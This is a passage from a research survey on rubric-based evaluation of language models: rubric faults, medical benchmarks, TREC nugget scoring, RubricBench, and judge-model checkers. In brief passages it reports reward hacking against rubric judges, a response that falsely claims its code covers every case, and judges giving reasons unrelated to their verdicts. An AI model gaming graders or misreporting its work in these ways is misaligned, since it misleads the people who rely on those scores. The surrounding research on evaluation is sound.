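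| Wrong or over-rigid requirement | A haiku about winter must include five academic citations |
| Misaligned weights | In a decision memo, the filename is worth 5 points and the recommendation 1 |
| Low power to separate good from bad | "Uses an equation" and "gives a distance in metres", which Responses A, B and C all meet |

RIFT also has a category for rubrics that a model can game by padding its answer.

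Wrong requirements in real rubrics can be hard to spot. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan. Some of the original criteria named a foreign emergency number, or a drug that isn't the usual choice there. They graded models with a plain translation of the rubrics and again with the adapted version. The verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria they had modified, compared with 7.3% when they only repeated the grading.

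A checker that can't verify a claim will usually guess. Rao and Callison-Burch's framework lets a judge model answer that it cannot assess a criterion, which would at least help a rubric author find criteria that lack a reference value.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) directly measured how only one of these faults, bundling, affects scores. HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark based on clinicians' own chats with models, has many criteria of the form "all of the following" or "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split each one into separate criteria, divided its points equally among them, and had the same judge regrade the same responses. Splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points out of 100 on the conversations that contained them, because responses could now get partial credit. Splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered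 scores by 8 to 16 points, because a response that met one of three options, for example, now got only a third of the points. The ranking of the six models stayed the same.

Dixit and Hosseini recommend that authors write bundled requirements as separate items. That is good advice when an answer must meet all of the requirements, but often bad when it must meet at least one of them. If the expert split K1 into half a point for the speed and half for the energy, a solver who used only energies would lose half a point despite giving a complete solution. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that "at least one of" may be what the author intended, and that only clinicians can settle which scoring is better.

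Aich and colleagues looked for misaligned weights in 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and programming tasks. For each task, GPT-5.5 played five experts, who voted on whether each criterion was essential. A criterion with n votes out of five gets a content validity ratio of (n − 2.5)/2.5, which runs from −1 to 1. They correlated these ratios with the weights the rubric writers had assigned. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where this was possible, the correlation was negative, so criteria with more weight tended to get fewer votes. The average correlation was only 0.195. But the panel included no human experts, so where its votes conflicted with a rubric's weights, the weights may have been right.

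Missing requirements are the hardest fault for a rubric author to see. Farrow and colleagues inserted single medical errors into otherwise unchanged responses and regraded them on three medical benchmarks, including HealthBench. Clinicians reviewed a sample and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The rubric scores often stayed the same, in one example despite a hundredfold overdose. Criteria aimed at known types of error caught more of the errors but also flagged some of the original responses, and an author has to predict an error to write a criterion for it.

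### How common the faults are

Dixit and Hosseini also used judge models to check medical benchmarks for RIFT faults, using an earlier version of the taxonomy. HealthBench Professional has 1,135 criteria for 525 conversations, and MentalHealthBench has 5,262 criteria for 1,215 conversations. The figures below are percentages of criteria with each fault, except in the last row, where they are percentages of conversations.

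| Fault | HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 as judge | HealthBench Professional, majority of five judges | MentalHealthBench, GLM-5.3 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or over-rigid | 65.4 | 55.9 | 43.9 |
| Subjective | 40.7 | 16.4 | 10.9 |
| Bundled | 29.6 | 11.3 | 3.6 |
| Unverifiable | 23.3 | 20.6 | 11.5 |
| Missing requirement | 97.7 | 89.1 | 64.0 |

The rates depend heavily on the judge. Across the five judges, the share of HealthBench Professional conversations found to have low power to separate good responses from bad ones ranged from 12.4% to 89.7%. The judges also disagreed about which criteria were faulty, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30 depending on the fault. The same models agreed well, at 0.74 to 0.88, on whether responses met the criteria.

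Judge models also tend to find faults in good rubrics. Aich and colleagues damaged expert-written rubrics in known ways and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each or say there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time, but recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A statistical classifier named the fault correctly 75.0% of the time, but it relied on measurements of how each rubric had changed from the undamaged original, and nobody auditing a real benchmark has that original.

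There are other reasons to doubt that more than half of the criteria in HealthBench Professional are wrong or over-rigid. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, used a language model with some manual checks to compare the same 1,135 criteria with clinical guidelines. A guideline passage supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria, and only 28 contradicted one. Both results can be right, because RIFT counts a criterion as over-rigid if the question neither asks for the content nor implies it. Physicians often want a warning that the user didn't think to ask about, and a judge model may treat a criterion that requires one as faulty. The figure for missing requirements is less surprising, since the benchmark has only about two criteria per conversation.

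Human reviewers found far fewer faults than the judge models did. For the Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians reviewed every criterion after a specialist had revised the list. At least one of them objected to 6.4% of all the criteria, and to 14.1% of those the specialist had left as plain translations. Most objections concerned structure (such as compound requirements and duplicates), medical accuracy, unclear wording or weights. The true rate of faults in HealthBench is probably closer to these figures than to the judge models' 55.9%, though the physicians checked a different set of criteria and may have been too lenient.

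### Criteria built from predicted errors

KWBench (Maloo, April 2026) tests whether a model notices what kind of problem it faces. Most of its 223 tasks come from real incidents at work, and each task contains a trap. In one, a manager wants a performance improvement plan for a senior engineer who once sued a former employer and is the only person who understands three critical systems. A conventional plan would include goals such as "participate in code reviews". If the engineer misses that goal, he can claim in court that his colleagues refused to cooperate. One criterion therefore requires the plan to include only goals he can meet on his own.

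KWBench rubrics start from mistakes like this. Before any model attempts the task, practitioners help list the errors that a competent but inexperienced person would make, and the core criteria have to catch them. A rubric is too easy if a response that makes these errors would still pass. Of the 1,131 core criteria, 28% are worded as something to avoid, and 74% of the tasks have at least one such criterion. Many of the other criteria require the insight that would have prevented the error.

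A response that fails any core criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the 16 models tested, passed all the core criteria on 27.9% of tasks. On the tasks it failed, it still met about 60% of the second-tier criteria, which cover qualities such as depth and use of the data. The benchmark was designed to expose this gap, where an answer is thorough and well organised but addresses the wrong problem. Every leading model scored zero on the improvement plan. Newer models may do better on the benchmark.

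Maloo argues that people who disagree about the ideal response can still agree that a predicted error is harmful. That seems true of the engineer's goals, but some core criteria require a particular decision. In a task about a company with six months of money left, the response has to choose layoffs over a 40% pay cut for everyone, on the grounds that a pay cut would drive away the best staff. An executive who understood that risk but still chose the pay cut would score zero. Maloo's own checklist includes a warning against rubrics that encode one right answer. No human experts have taken the test, so it's hard to tell how many of the zeros come from missed traps rather than differences of opinion.

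### Criteria taken from guidelines

Experts who write criteria from their own judgement can be accused of choosing them arbitrarily. In *GAPS*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise HealthBench on these grounds, saying that its physicians gave no transparent reason for ranking one key point above another. Their alternative, GAPS, is a lung cancer benchmark with 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, all of which a program derived from published evidence.

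The evidence is a fixed collection made up of a US clinical guideline and the papers reached by following citations up to three steps from it. For each question, a language model working as an agent specifies the patient group, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. It searches the collection, starting with guidelines and moving down to trials and weaker studies, and writes an answer. It then extracts criteria from the answer and records the source of each.

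Each question averages about 12 positive criteria, in three tiers. "Must-have" criteria cover the central recommendation, "should-have" criteria cover conditions and qualifications, and "nice-to-have" criteria cover extras such as advice on monitoring. Each question also averages about seven pitfall criteria, graded by the harm the error could do. The worst errors, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take, reduce the score to zero.

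A critic can look up the source of any GAPS criterion, which isn't possible with most rubrics. But a guideline doesn't specify which of its details a good answer must mention or how much weight each should get. In GAPS, a language model, not a physician, makes those choices, and *RubricBench* (2026) found that model-written criteria are more often unnecessary or extremely rigid than human-written ones. Seven of the 92 GAPS questions concern cases where the evidence is limited or conflicting, such as a lung nodule found during pregnancy, so their criteria depend partly on the model's inference.

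Chen and colleagues report that their automated grading agreed with five senior clinicians 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. That supports the verdicts on responses, but it doesn't show that the clinicians would have chosen the same criteria. Guidelines support 89% of the clinical criteria in HealthBench's professional version, which seems to weaken the criticism of HealthBench but doesn't justify the weights assigned to those criteria.

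A criterion can cite a source and still be out of date. AusClinBench had a source for its outdated answer on rheumatic fever, and the GAPS collection is built around a 2025 edition of its guideline, so its criteria may become outdated when the guideline is revised.

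## Key points written by people and by models

Evaluators were listing key points long before language models could write or check them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams submit their systems' answers to the same questions and NIST's assessors judge them. *Overview of the TREC 2003 Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a main task made up of factoid, list and definition questions. Answers to definition questions can be partly right, so assessors can't simply mark them right or wrong as they can with factoid answers.

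### Nuggets

To give partial credit, NIST broke a good definition into nuggets, which are facts that an assessor can mark as present or absent in a response. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees tested the idea in a pilot with 25 questions and eight systems. For each question, an assessor read all the responses and a definition by the question's author, then listed the nuggets. The assessor marked the nuggets that a good definition must include as vital, and checked each response for every nugget, vital or not. Assessors later called the other nuggets "okay".

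For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the list had six nuggets. The three vital ones were his acting, his accident and his treatment. The others were his activism on spinal cord injury, his autobiography and his activism for embryo research. One system's response covered his acting, his accident and his activism on spinal cord injury. Recall counts only vital nuggets, so the response's recall was 2/3.

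If recall were the only measure, a system could get full marks by returning the whole document collection. The usual remedy is to measure precision as well, which here would be the share of the response's facts that are on the list. But the assessors found it unworkable to count all the facts in a response, so Voorhees used length instead. Each nugget found, vital or okay, added 100 characters to the response's length allowance, and a response that exceeded its allowance lost points. Okay nuggets earned no other credit.

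Two assessors separately listed key points for each question. Their lists ranked the eight systems in the same order, except that two adjacent systems with very similar scores were swapped, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.93. However, these systems were easy to tell apart, with average response lengths ranging from 34 to more than 1,200 characters.

The distinction between vital and okay nuggets led to many zero scores in the full evaluation, which had 50 definition questions and 54 runs (a run is one system's answers to all the questions). Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, found that the median score was zero on 22 of the questions. If a question has only one or two vital nuggets, a good response can easily miss them. In the 2005 evaluation, the only vital nugget for the F-16 fighter was that the first ones were built in 1974.

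Lin and Demner-Fushman asked nine people to relabel the 2003 nuggets as vital or okay, without changing the nuggets or the record of which responses contained them. The new rankings of the runs had an average tau of 0.896 with the official ranking. Lin and Demner-Fushman suggested pooling the labels, so that a nugget's weight depends on how many people call it vital. Adding a second person's labels made the scores represent the whole group's opinions significantly better, but adding more people's labels made little further difference.

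### AutoNuggetizer

In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) used a language model for both of the assessor's jobs, listing nuggets and finding them in answers. Their program, AutoNuggetizer, evaluates systems that search a document collection and write an answer from what they find. They tested it at TREC's 2024 track for such systems, which had 301 questions from Bing's search logs and a collection of 113 million passages.

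The program works as follows:

1. An automatic relevance grader called UMBRELA rates passages and passes on those that are at least related to the question.
2. GPT-4o works through these passages and keeps updating a list of nuggets. Each nugget has 1 to 12 words, the most important come first, and the list can't exceed 30.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget vital or okay. The program then sorts the list by importance and keeps the top 20, which mostly removes okay nuggets.
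4. For each answer, GPT-4o assigns every nugget one of three labels: support, partial support or no support.

The program then calculates two kinds of recall. Both are strict, so partial support counts for nothing.

V_strict = vital nuggets with full support / all vital nuggets

A_strict = all nuggets with full support / all nuggets

V_strict is the main measure. One question asked how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade, which carried enslaved people across the Atlantic. GPT-4o answered that the rulers captured people inland, took them to the coast and sold them to Europeans, and that their part in the trade was crucial. Here are five nuggets from the automatic list, with the label each received for this answer.

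| Nugget: African rulers … | Importance | Label |
|---|---|---|
| captured people and sold them to Europeans | Vital | Support |
| waged wars to capture more people | Vital | No support |
| traded people for firearms | Vital | Partial support |
| were crucial to the scale of the trade | Vital | Support |
| increased slavery within Africa through the trade | Okay | Partial support |

On these five nuggets, V_strict is 2/4 = 0.5 and A_strict is 2/5 = 0.4. Pradeep and colleagues also show five nuggets from a list that a NIST assessor had edited. The answer supports the only vital one, that the rulers sold slaves to European traders. It doesn't mention the sale of war captives, criminals or debtors, which the assessor had listed as three separate okay nuggets, and it doesn't support the fifth nugget, on the lasting harm to Africa. On that sample, V_strict is 1 and A_strict is 0.2. Neither sample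 is a full list, so these aren't the answer's real scores, but they show how much a score can depend on who decides which facts are vital and how finely to divide them.

NIST's assessors judged 45 runs on 56 topics (TREC's term for questions). For 36 topics, they edited a draft list of 30 model-written nuggets while consulting the relevant passages. For the other 20, they wrote the list themselves. The assessor who had written or edited a list then looked for its nuggets in the answers by hand. Writing a list took about 2.5 hours per topic, and editing one took about an hour. At that rate, writing lists for all 301 topics would take around 750 hours, not including the time to check answers.

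The assessors' lists had about 14 nuggets per topic, of which about 60% were vital. The fully automatic lists for the same topics had 18 or 19, and 66% to 70% were vital.

### Good at ranking systems, poor at grading answers

Pradeep and colleagues ranked the 45 runs by average V_strict, once with the fully automatic method and once with the assessors' work. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.887 when the assessors edited nuggets and 0.727 when they wrote them from scratch. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite order is (1 − τ)/2, which is about 6% in the first case and 14% in the second.

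Some of the difference between 0.887 and 0.727 comes from the number of topics, because an average over 20 topics is noisier than one over 36. When Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 of the edited topics, tau fell to 0.826. They suggest that the rest may be due to anchoring, where an assessor who starts from a model's draft keeps some of its choices, so the edited list resembles the automatic one. If so, 0.887 overstates the agreement. But an hour per topic gave assessors enough time to think about the drafts rather than just approve them.

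The figure of 0.887 is high by the standards of human agreement, close to the 0.896 that Lin and Demner-Fushman got when people merely relabelled the same nuggets. But Pradeep and colleagues didn't have a second assessor repeat the work, so we don't know how closely two people would have agreed on these runs.

Within a single topic, the automatic method was much less reliable. Pradeep and colleagues ranked the 45 answers to each topic separately and averaged the taus. Against edited nuggets, the average was 0.490, so the two methods ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. An edited list has about nine vital nuggets, so one changed verdict moves an answer's score by about 11 points out of 100, but it moves a run's average over 36 topics by only 0.3 points. A developer can use the automatic scores to decide which of two systems is better overall, but not to identify bad answers.

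Pradeep and colleagues then kept the edited nuggets and automated only the matching. The average tau within a topic rose from 0.490 to 0.662, so the share of reversed pairs fell from about a quarter to a sixth. Nuggets written from scratch gave a similar improvement. The remaining disagreement comes from the matching, where GPT-4o was somewhat stricter than the assessors. On the edited nuggets, it gave partial support 18.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the assessors, and strict recall gives no credit for partial support.

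### Nuggets at TREC 2025

In the next year's track, models did more of the drafting. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that several models from different companies each proposed nuggets, and GPT-4.1 merged them. Assessors then rewrote unclear nuggets, split complex ones and adjusted their importance. The track kept V_strict but dropped lists written from scratch, so even its most manual setting started from a model's draft. This saves time, but without lists written from scratch, the track can no longer measure anchoring.

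In another track, people still do all the work. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) reports that assessors compared 24,399 sentences from systems' reports with the nuggets by hand and found that only 9,485 mentioned one.

Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026), in *Too Many Questions*, tried to write useful nuggets without human editing. They argue that models tend to produce generic nuggets that can't distinguish the best systems because every competent system covers them. Their method shows a model two responses to the same question, one of which a judge model preferred, and asks what information the preferred response handles well and the other doesn't. Each answer becomes a nugget phrased as a question, with up to 20 per topic.

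Dietz and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with NIST's manual rankings from three 2025 tracks. Most taus were between 0.6 and 0.8, and the best method depended on the track. Nuggets that a model wrote from the question alone did surprisingly well on two of the three tracks, and often five of them were enough. The researchers take this as a possible sign that the questions are too easy to need a search. Their method also did best on two measures when a response's score was its highest grade on any one nugget. This score can help rank systems, but it doesn't measure how many of the nuggets a response covers.

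### RubricBench

AutoNuggetizer extracts facts from documents, but many chatbot questions come without any, so a model that writes criteria for them has to work out from the instruction alone what a good response needs. *RubricBench* (March 2026) tests this with 1,147 pairs of responses, each with a human verdict on which is better. The pairs cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction following and safety.

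The benchmark uses only difficult pairs of responses, taken from existing datasets. In some, the instruction has many requirements, including unstated ones. In others, the worse response looks better because it is longer, better formatted or more confident. The benchmark also includes pairs on which judge models had reasoned badly. Two annotators independently wrote yes/no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria.

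Each judge model chose the better response in each pair under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge agreed with the human verdict, where guessing would give 50%.

| Judge model | Human rubric | Its own rubric | No rubric | Gain from human over own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
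| Gemini-3-Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 56.4 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 38.8 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 52.0 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 51.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 57.3 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 40.2 | 26.7 |

Most judges gained only a few points from writing their own rubric, and about 27 more when it was replaced with the human-written one. The same model did the checking each time, so the extra gain must come from the criteria. The gap between the two rubrics was somewhat smaller for stronger judges, but it was still 22 points for Gemini-3-Pro.

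Sampling more rubrics didn't improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, which was 48.0% with four rubrics per question and 46.8% with 32. Asking models to revise their rubrics made almost no difference. Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% with only two randomly chosen human criteria per question, compared with 58.0% when it used a full rubric it had written itself.

One user asked for Java code to convert database queries from SQL to MongoDB's format, "to handle all the cases". No such program can handle every case. The human-written rubric required the response to say so and to specify which cases it covers. The model-written rubric required the code to handle every case and to use a particular software library that the user hadn't mentioned. The judge then preferred a response that falsely claimed to cover everything over one that acknowledged its solution was partial.

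In another case, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded a response that assumed 3% and penalised one that asked. The gap between the two kinds of rubric was largest on safety questions, where the better response is often a refusal. Gemini-3-Flash got 25% to 29% of these right with model-written rubrics and about 90% with human-written ones.

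*RubricBench* also measures how much generated rubrics overlap with human ones. Suppose a model wrote five criteria for the ramp question and two of them matched K1 and K4. It would have recovered 2/4 of the human key points, and 3/5 of its criteria would match none of them. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and between 54% and 76% of the criteria they generated had no match. The method that recovered the most starts from general criteria chosen by people.

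*RubricBench* calls the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh because some may be sensible requirements that the annotators left out to keep their lists short. Model-written lists tend to be longer. *Rubricon* (2026) gives the average number of criteria that six automatic methods wrote for four benchmarks with expert rubrics. The automatic rubrics were longer than the experts' in 18 of the 24 combinations of method and benchmark. On one benchmark, the experts averaged 7.4 criteria, while one method averaged 26.7. Each additional criterion requires another verdict, and an irrelevant one also dilutes the score.

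Accuracy without a rubric is low partly because the chosen pairs mislead judge models, so the 27-point gap shouldn't be expected on ordinary questions. Generated rubrics can still lower accuracy on those questions. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% on three general benchmarks of human preferences without a rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it had written itself. On RubricBench, GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% with its own rubrics and 61.1% without any.

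On some tasks, model-written rubrics do at least as well as human ones. *Writer-R1* (2026) compares sources of rubrics for open-ended writing. Three versions of DeepSeek's model scored 0.803, 0.824 and 0.838 on a writing benchmark with human-curated rubrics, and 0.809, 0.855 and 0.849 with rubrics from another model, Kimi-K2. Rubrics from DeepSeek-R1 beat the human ones for only one of the three versions. The differences are small, and a rubric that helps a model write well may not be useful for picking the better of two finished texts.

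### Which step needs people

In both AutoNuggetizer and RubricBench, model grading came much closer to human judgements when people wrote the list of key points or criteria and a model did the checking. Part of the improvement in AutoNuggetizer is expected, because two methods agree more when they share a list. The result shows that differences between the lists cause much of the disagreement, but not that the human assessors' lists are better. RubricBench provides stronger evidence that human-written lists are better, because it tests each rubric against a separate human verdict on the responses.

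Writing the lists would also take people less work than checking answers against them. An evaluator writes one list per question, but every new system adds more verdicts. In the 2024 track, applying 56 lists of about 14 nuggets each to 45 runs requires roughly 35,000 verdicts.

How much human work the list needs depends on the question. When good source documents exist, a model can extract most of the relevant facts, and an hour of editing may be enough. But a model could not have learned from any document that the user's savings question lacked an interest rate. The human rubrics in RubricBench help most with unstated requirements like this, and an editor who starts from a model's long list of plausible criteria might overlook them too. Neither study tests whether editing would make a model's list as good as a human-written one on such questions.

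Key points written entirely by models are probably good enough for ranking systems over many factual questions. People should write the key points, or at least edit them, if the scores will be used to judge a particular answer or to train a model.

### Learning criteria from people's judgements

People can also contribute by marking the better of two responses, without writing criteria. Sun and colleagues start from about 36,600 pairs marked this way in HelpSteer3, a public dataset. For each pair, they ask a model which criterion tells the two responses apart, rather than what makes a response good. This produces a bank of about 1,000 reusable criteria. They then train a small network to weight the criteria and determine which ones suit a given question. They repeatedly add criteria for the pairs that the method gets wrong or only just gets right. To grade responses to a new question, the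 method selects six criteria from the bank before it is given any response.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, these criteria reached 82.8% accuracy on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% for the human rubrics and 59.0% for the model's own. Their average across this judge and four others was 80.6%. When Sun and colleagues weighted the six selected criteria equally, accuracy fell to 64.3%, so most of the improvement depends on the learned weights as well as the wording.

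This nearly closes the gap that RubricBench found, but the result calls for caution. HelpSteer3 is also one of the sources of RubricBench's pairs. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long word sequences with the test, but the rest still resemble it in style and in the kinds of question people asked. On safety, the learned criteria scored 83.8% and the human ones 92.5%. The two sets of criteria also led to different verdicts on 27% of all pairs, and each was right in about half of those cases. For example, when a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, the learned criteria favoured a neat list of suggestions, while the human rubric required the revised text.

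*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) learns criteria from the comments that experts leave on drafts. A model reads a set of comments and infers a rubric. It then uses the rubric to predict what the expert wrote about other passages, compares its predictions with the real comments, and revises the criteria that produced wrong predictions. For research proposals, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine. The new ones covered problems such as literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

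Across nine tasks, a judge model rated how well the predicted comments matched the originals on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first version of the learned rubric and 4.93 after revision. With three similar past comments instead of a rubric, it was 3.97. For six of the tasks, Yoshida and colleagues also compared the learned rubrics with existing reference rubrics. On average, revision raised the score for covering the reference criteria by 1.17 points out of 10 and lowered the score for avoiding inappropriate criteria by 0.19.

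However, only two of the nine tasks use real comments. On essays, the score rose from 7.98 without a rubric to 8.71 with the revised one. On research proposals, it rose from 3.00 to 3.42, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of the no-rubric scores over five runs (0.57). For the other seven tasks, a model had written the comments from existing rubrics, so there was already a written list of criteria for the method to rediscover. The largest improvement, from 1.18 to 7.43, was on one of these seven, a cybersecurity task. The proposal comments all came from a single reviewer, and the experiment doesn't show whether criteria learned from one expert would satisfy another.

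## Checking a response against its criteria

Once an evaluator has a list of criteria, a checker decides which ones a response meets. Here are six kinds of checker, from strictest to loosest.

| Checker | What goes in | What comes out | Cost | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number or string test | The extracted answer, the stored answer and a tolerance | Pass or fail | Almost nothing | It rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form |
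| Unit test | Code from the response, with chosen inputs and expected outputs | Pass or fail on each input | A little computing time, plus the work of writing the tests | It passes code that goes wrong on other inputs |
| Program written from a criterion | The question and the whole response | Points | Under a second per response, once a model has written the program | It rewards wording that tends to go with quality |
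| Judge model, one criterion per call | The question, the response and one criterion | A verdict, usually with a reason | One model call per criterion | It accepts part of the criterion, or the right topic with the wrong claim |
| Judge model, whole rubric | The question, the response and every criterion | A verdict on each criterion, or one grade | One model call per response | One verdict can influence another, and weaker models struggle with long lists |
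| Free-form judging | The question and one or two responses | An overall score or a preference | One model call, and no rubric to write | It hides the reasons for the score |

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judge models, describes rule-based checks as precise but limited to a narrow set of requirements. Unit tests are similarly precise and limited, since they can only detect errors that change the output. Suppose the ramp question asked for a function that returns the sliding distance for any height h and friction coefficient μ. The evaluator could require an output of 20 for h = 5 and μ = 0.25, and an output of 4 for h = 2 and μ = 0.5. A function that always divides the height by 0.25 would pass the first test and fail the second. But a function that used Response B's wrong physics would pass both tests and any others the evaluator added, because B's two errors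 cancel for all values of h and μ.

### Two checkers on the ramp question

K2 requires the friction force μmg or the deceleration μg, and the simplest program searches the response for either expression. K4 requires the answer, 20 m, and a program can test whether the final quantity is within 3% of it. A judge model would instead receive the question, the response and one key point, and return a verdict with a reason. The table shows what the program would do, and what a judge would do if it made no mistakes.

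| Response | K2, program | K2, ideal judge | K4, program | K4, ideal judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| B | Met | Not met | Met | Met |
| C | Met | Met | Not met | Not met |

The program passes Response B on K2 because "μg/2" contains "μg", even though the deceleration is half the correct value. The evaluator could add a rule to exclude "μg/2", but the search would still miss a response that describes the friction force as a quarter of the block's weight, which is correct here but contains neither formula. On K4, the program's only mistake is to reject "twenty metres", and converting number words into digits would fix that. So it makes sense to have the program check K4 and the judge check K2.

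Judges make mistakes on single criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes judges that treated meeting part of a criterion as meeting all of it. One criterion required an explanation of at least three separate items, and the judge gave full credit for several examples without checking that the response explained each one. A judge can also match a criterion's topic instead of its claim. Response B could lead to this error because it discusses how friction slows the block. B also ends with the right number, which could make the rest look more convincing to the judge.

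### Turning criteria into code

Searching for a formula takes one line of code, but most criteria need much more. Dhole and colleagues produced the Python functions of ExecRubrics by giving a language model a benchmark's criteria, such as cogency or emotional appeal, with a one-sentence definition of each. Each function takes the question and a response and returns points for one criterion. The response's score is the sum of these points.

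A program can include conditions that a plain list of weighted criteria can't express. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, the program can award points for recommending other antibiotics and deduct points for recommending amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, without a warning.

Dhole and colleagues tested three versions of the method. In the simplest, the model wrote plain Python. In the second, its code could also call functions built on two standard language-processing libraries, NLTK and spaCy, for tasks such as finding names and detecting negation. The third offered a wider range of ready-made tools, including checks for readability and medical warning signs. Three models wrote programs in each version, giving nine sets per benchmark. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each grader preferred the better response, and includes only some of the programs.

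| Grader | Medical answers | Arguments | Assistant replies | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no rubric | 64 | 90 | 79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B with the worded criteria | 52 | 76 | 62 | 1.69 |
| Program by GPT-5.5, no tools | 53 | 81 | 64 | 0.011 |
| Program by Gemini 3.5 Flash, no tools | 48 | 82 | 75 | 0.009 |
| Program by Claude Sonnet 4.6, no tools | 40 | 76 | 65 | 0.023 |
| Program by Claude Sonnet 4.6, wider tools | 42 | 91 | 70 | 0.13 |

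The programs ran much faster than the judge model. Gemini's program without tools was 192 times faster, and even Claude's program with the wider tools was 13 times faster.

Their accuracy is harder to assess because the headline figures come from the best of nine programs on each benchmark, and no program was best on all three. The one that reached 91% on arguments reached only 42% on medical answers. Ties count as errors, so a program can score below 50% without favouring the worse responses. The wider tools improved accuracy on arguments for all three models, but no version did much better than chance on medical answers. Some of Gemini's tool functions were wrappers that did almost nothing.

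GPT-5.5 without a rubric, a stronger baseline than Qwen3-30B, beat every program on medical answers and assistant replies and came within a point of the best program on arguments. It takes less than a second per query, so there is little reason to use the programs unless the evaluator needs millions of scores or wants to inspect the scoring line by line.

The experiment also provides little evidence about checking key points. Each benchmark had 5 to 14 general criteria, and the same functions graded every response. A program for K2 would have to look for specific physics, however it was worded, and Dhole and colleagues didn't test that kind of program.

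### One call per criterion

If a program can't check a criterion, a model has to judge it, and the evaluator must decide how many criteria to include in each call. Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric framework sends each criterion to each judge separately, so a rubric with 14 criteria and a panel of three judges needs 42 calls. Each call returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with a sentence or two citing evidence from the response. The framework then combines the judges' verdicts, for example by majority vote.

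Separate calls for each criterion are meant to prevent the halo effect, in which one impression influences every verdict. Psychologists have known about this effect in human raters for a century. Separate verdicts also make a score easier to audit. When two judges graded the research reports described earlier, they disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% of those that called for lists or depth, a difference that an overall score would have hidden. The judges' written reasons are less trustworthy than their verdicts, because a model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision.

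Rao and Callison-Burch tested the framework on college chemistry answers that teaching assistants had marked on 27 yes/no criteria. Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict as the assistants 78.0% of the time, and 80.7% after seeing five marked examples. An older and much smaller model, trained on marked answers from the same dataset, had reached 86.8%, so a general-purpose judge isn't always the best one available. These results don't show whether separate calls helped.

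To compare grading criteria one at a time with grading them together, the same judge has to grade the same criteria both ways. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) did this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* with three recent judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The judges graded about 1,000 responses from nine sets, with roughly five criteria per response. They received either one criterion per call or the whole rubric at once, and in both cases returned a separate verdict on each criterion.

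Judging the whole rubric at once was slightly more accurate than judging the criteria in separate calls, by 1.5 points for Luna, 1.4 for Gemini and 0.3 for DeepSeek. The gains for Luna and Gemini came from one set, essays by language learners, where each gained about six points. Without the essays, the differences ranged from −0.7 to +1.2 points, and none was statistically significant. Separate calls were not clearly better, as they should have been if halo effects were causing many errors.

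The choice still matters for individual verdicts. Luna changed 24.3% of its verdicts between the two conditions, compared with 13.8% when it repeated the whole-rubric grading on a sample of the responses. The figures were 11.6% and 7.4% for Gemini, and 22.6% and 12.1% for DeepSeek. The two runs were eight days apart, so model updates could explain some of the extra changes. If the method caused most of them, it worsened verdicts about as often as it improved them.

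Grading each criterion in a separate call took about five times as many requests as grading the whole rubric at once, but cost only 1.8 times as much with Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much with DeepSeek. Grading everything with Gemini cost about $20 with separate calls and about $11 with whole rubrics.

### Evidence in favour of splitting

Pan and colleagues instead found that judges were more accurate when given one criterion per call than when given the whole checklist. Asking for reasoning before the verdict also helped, and the two changes together reduced the differences between judges.

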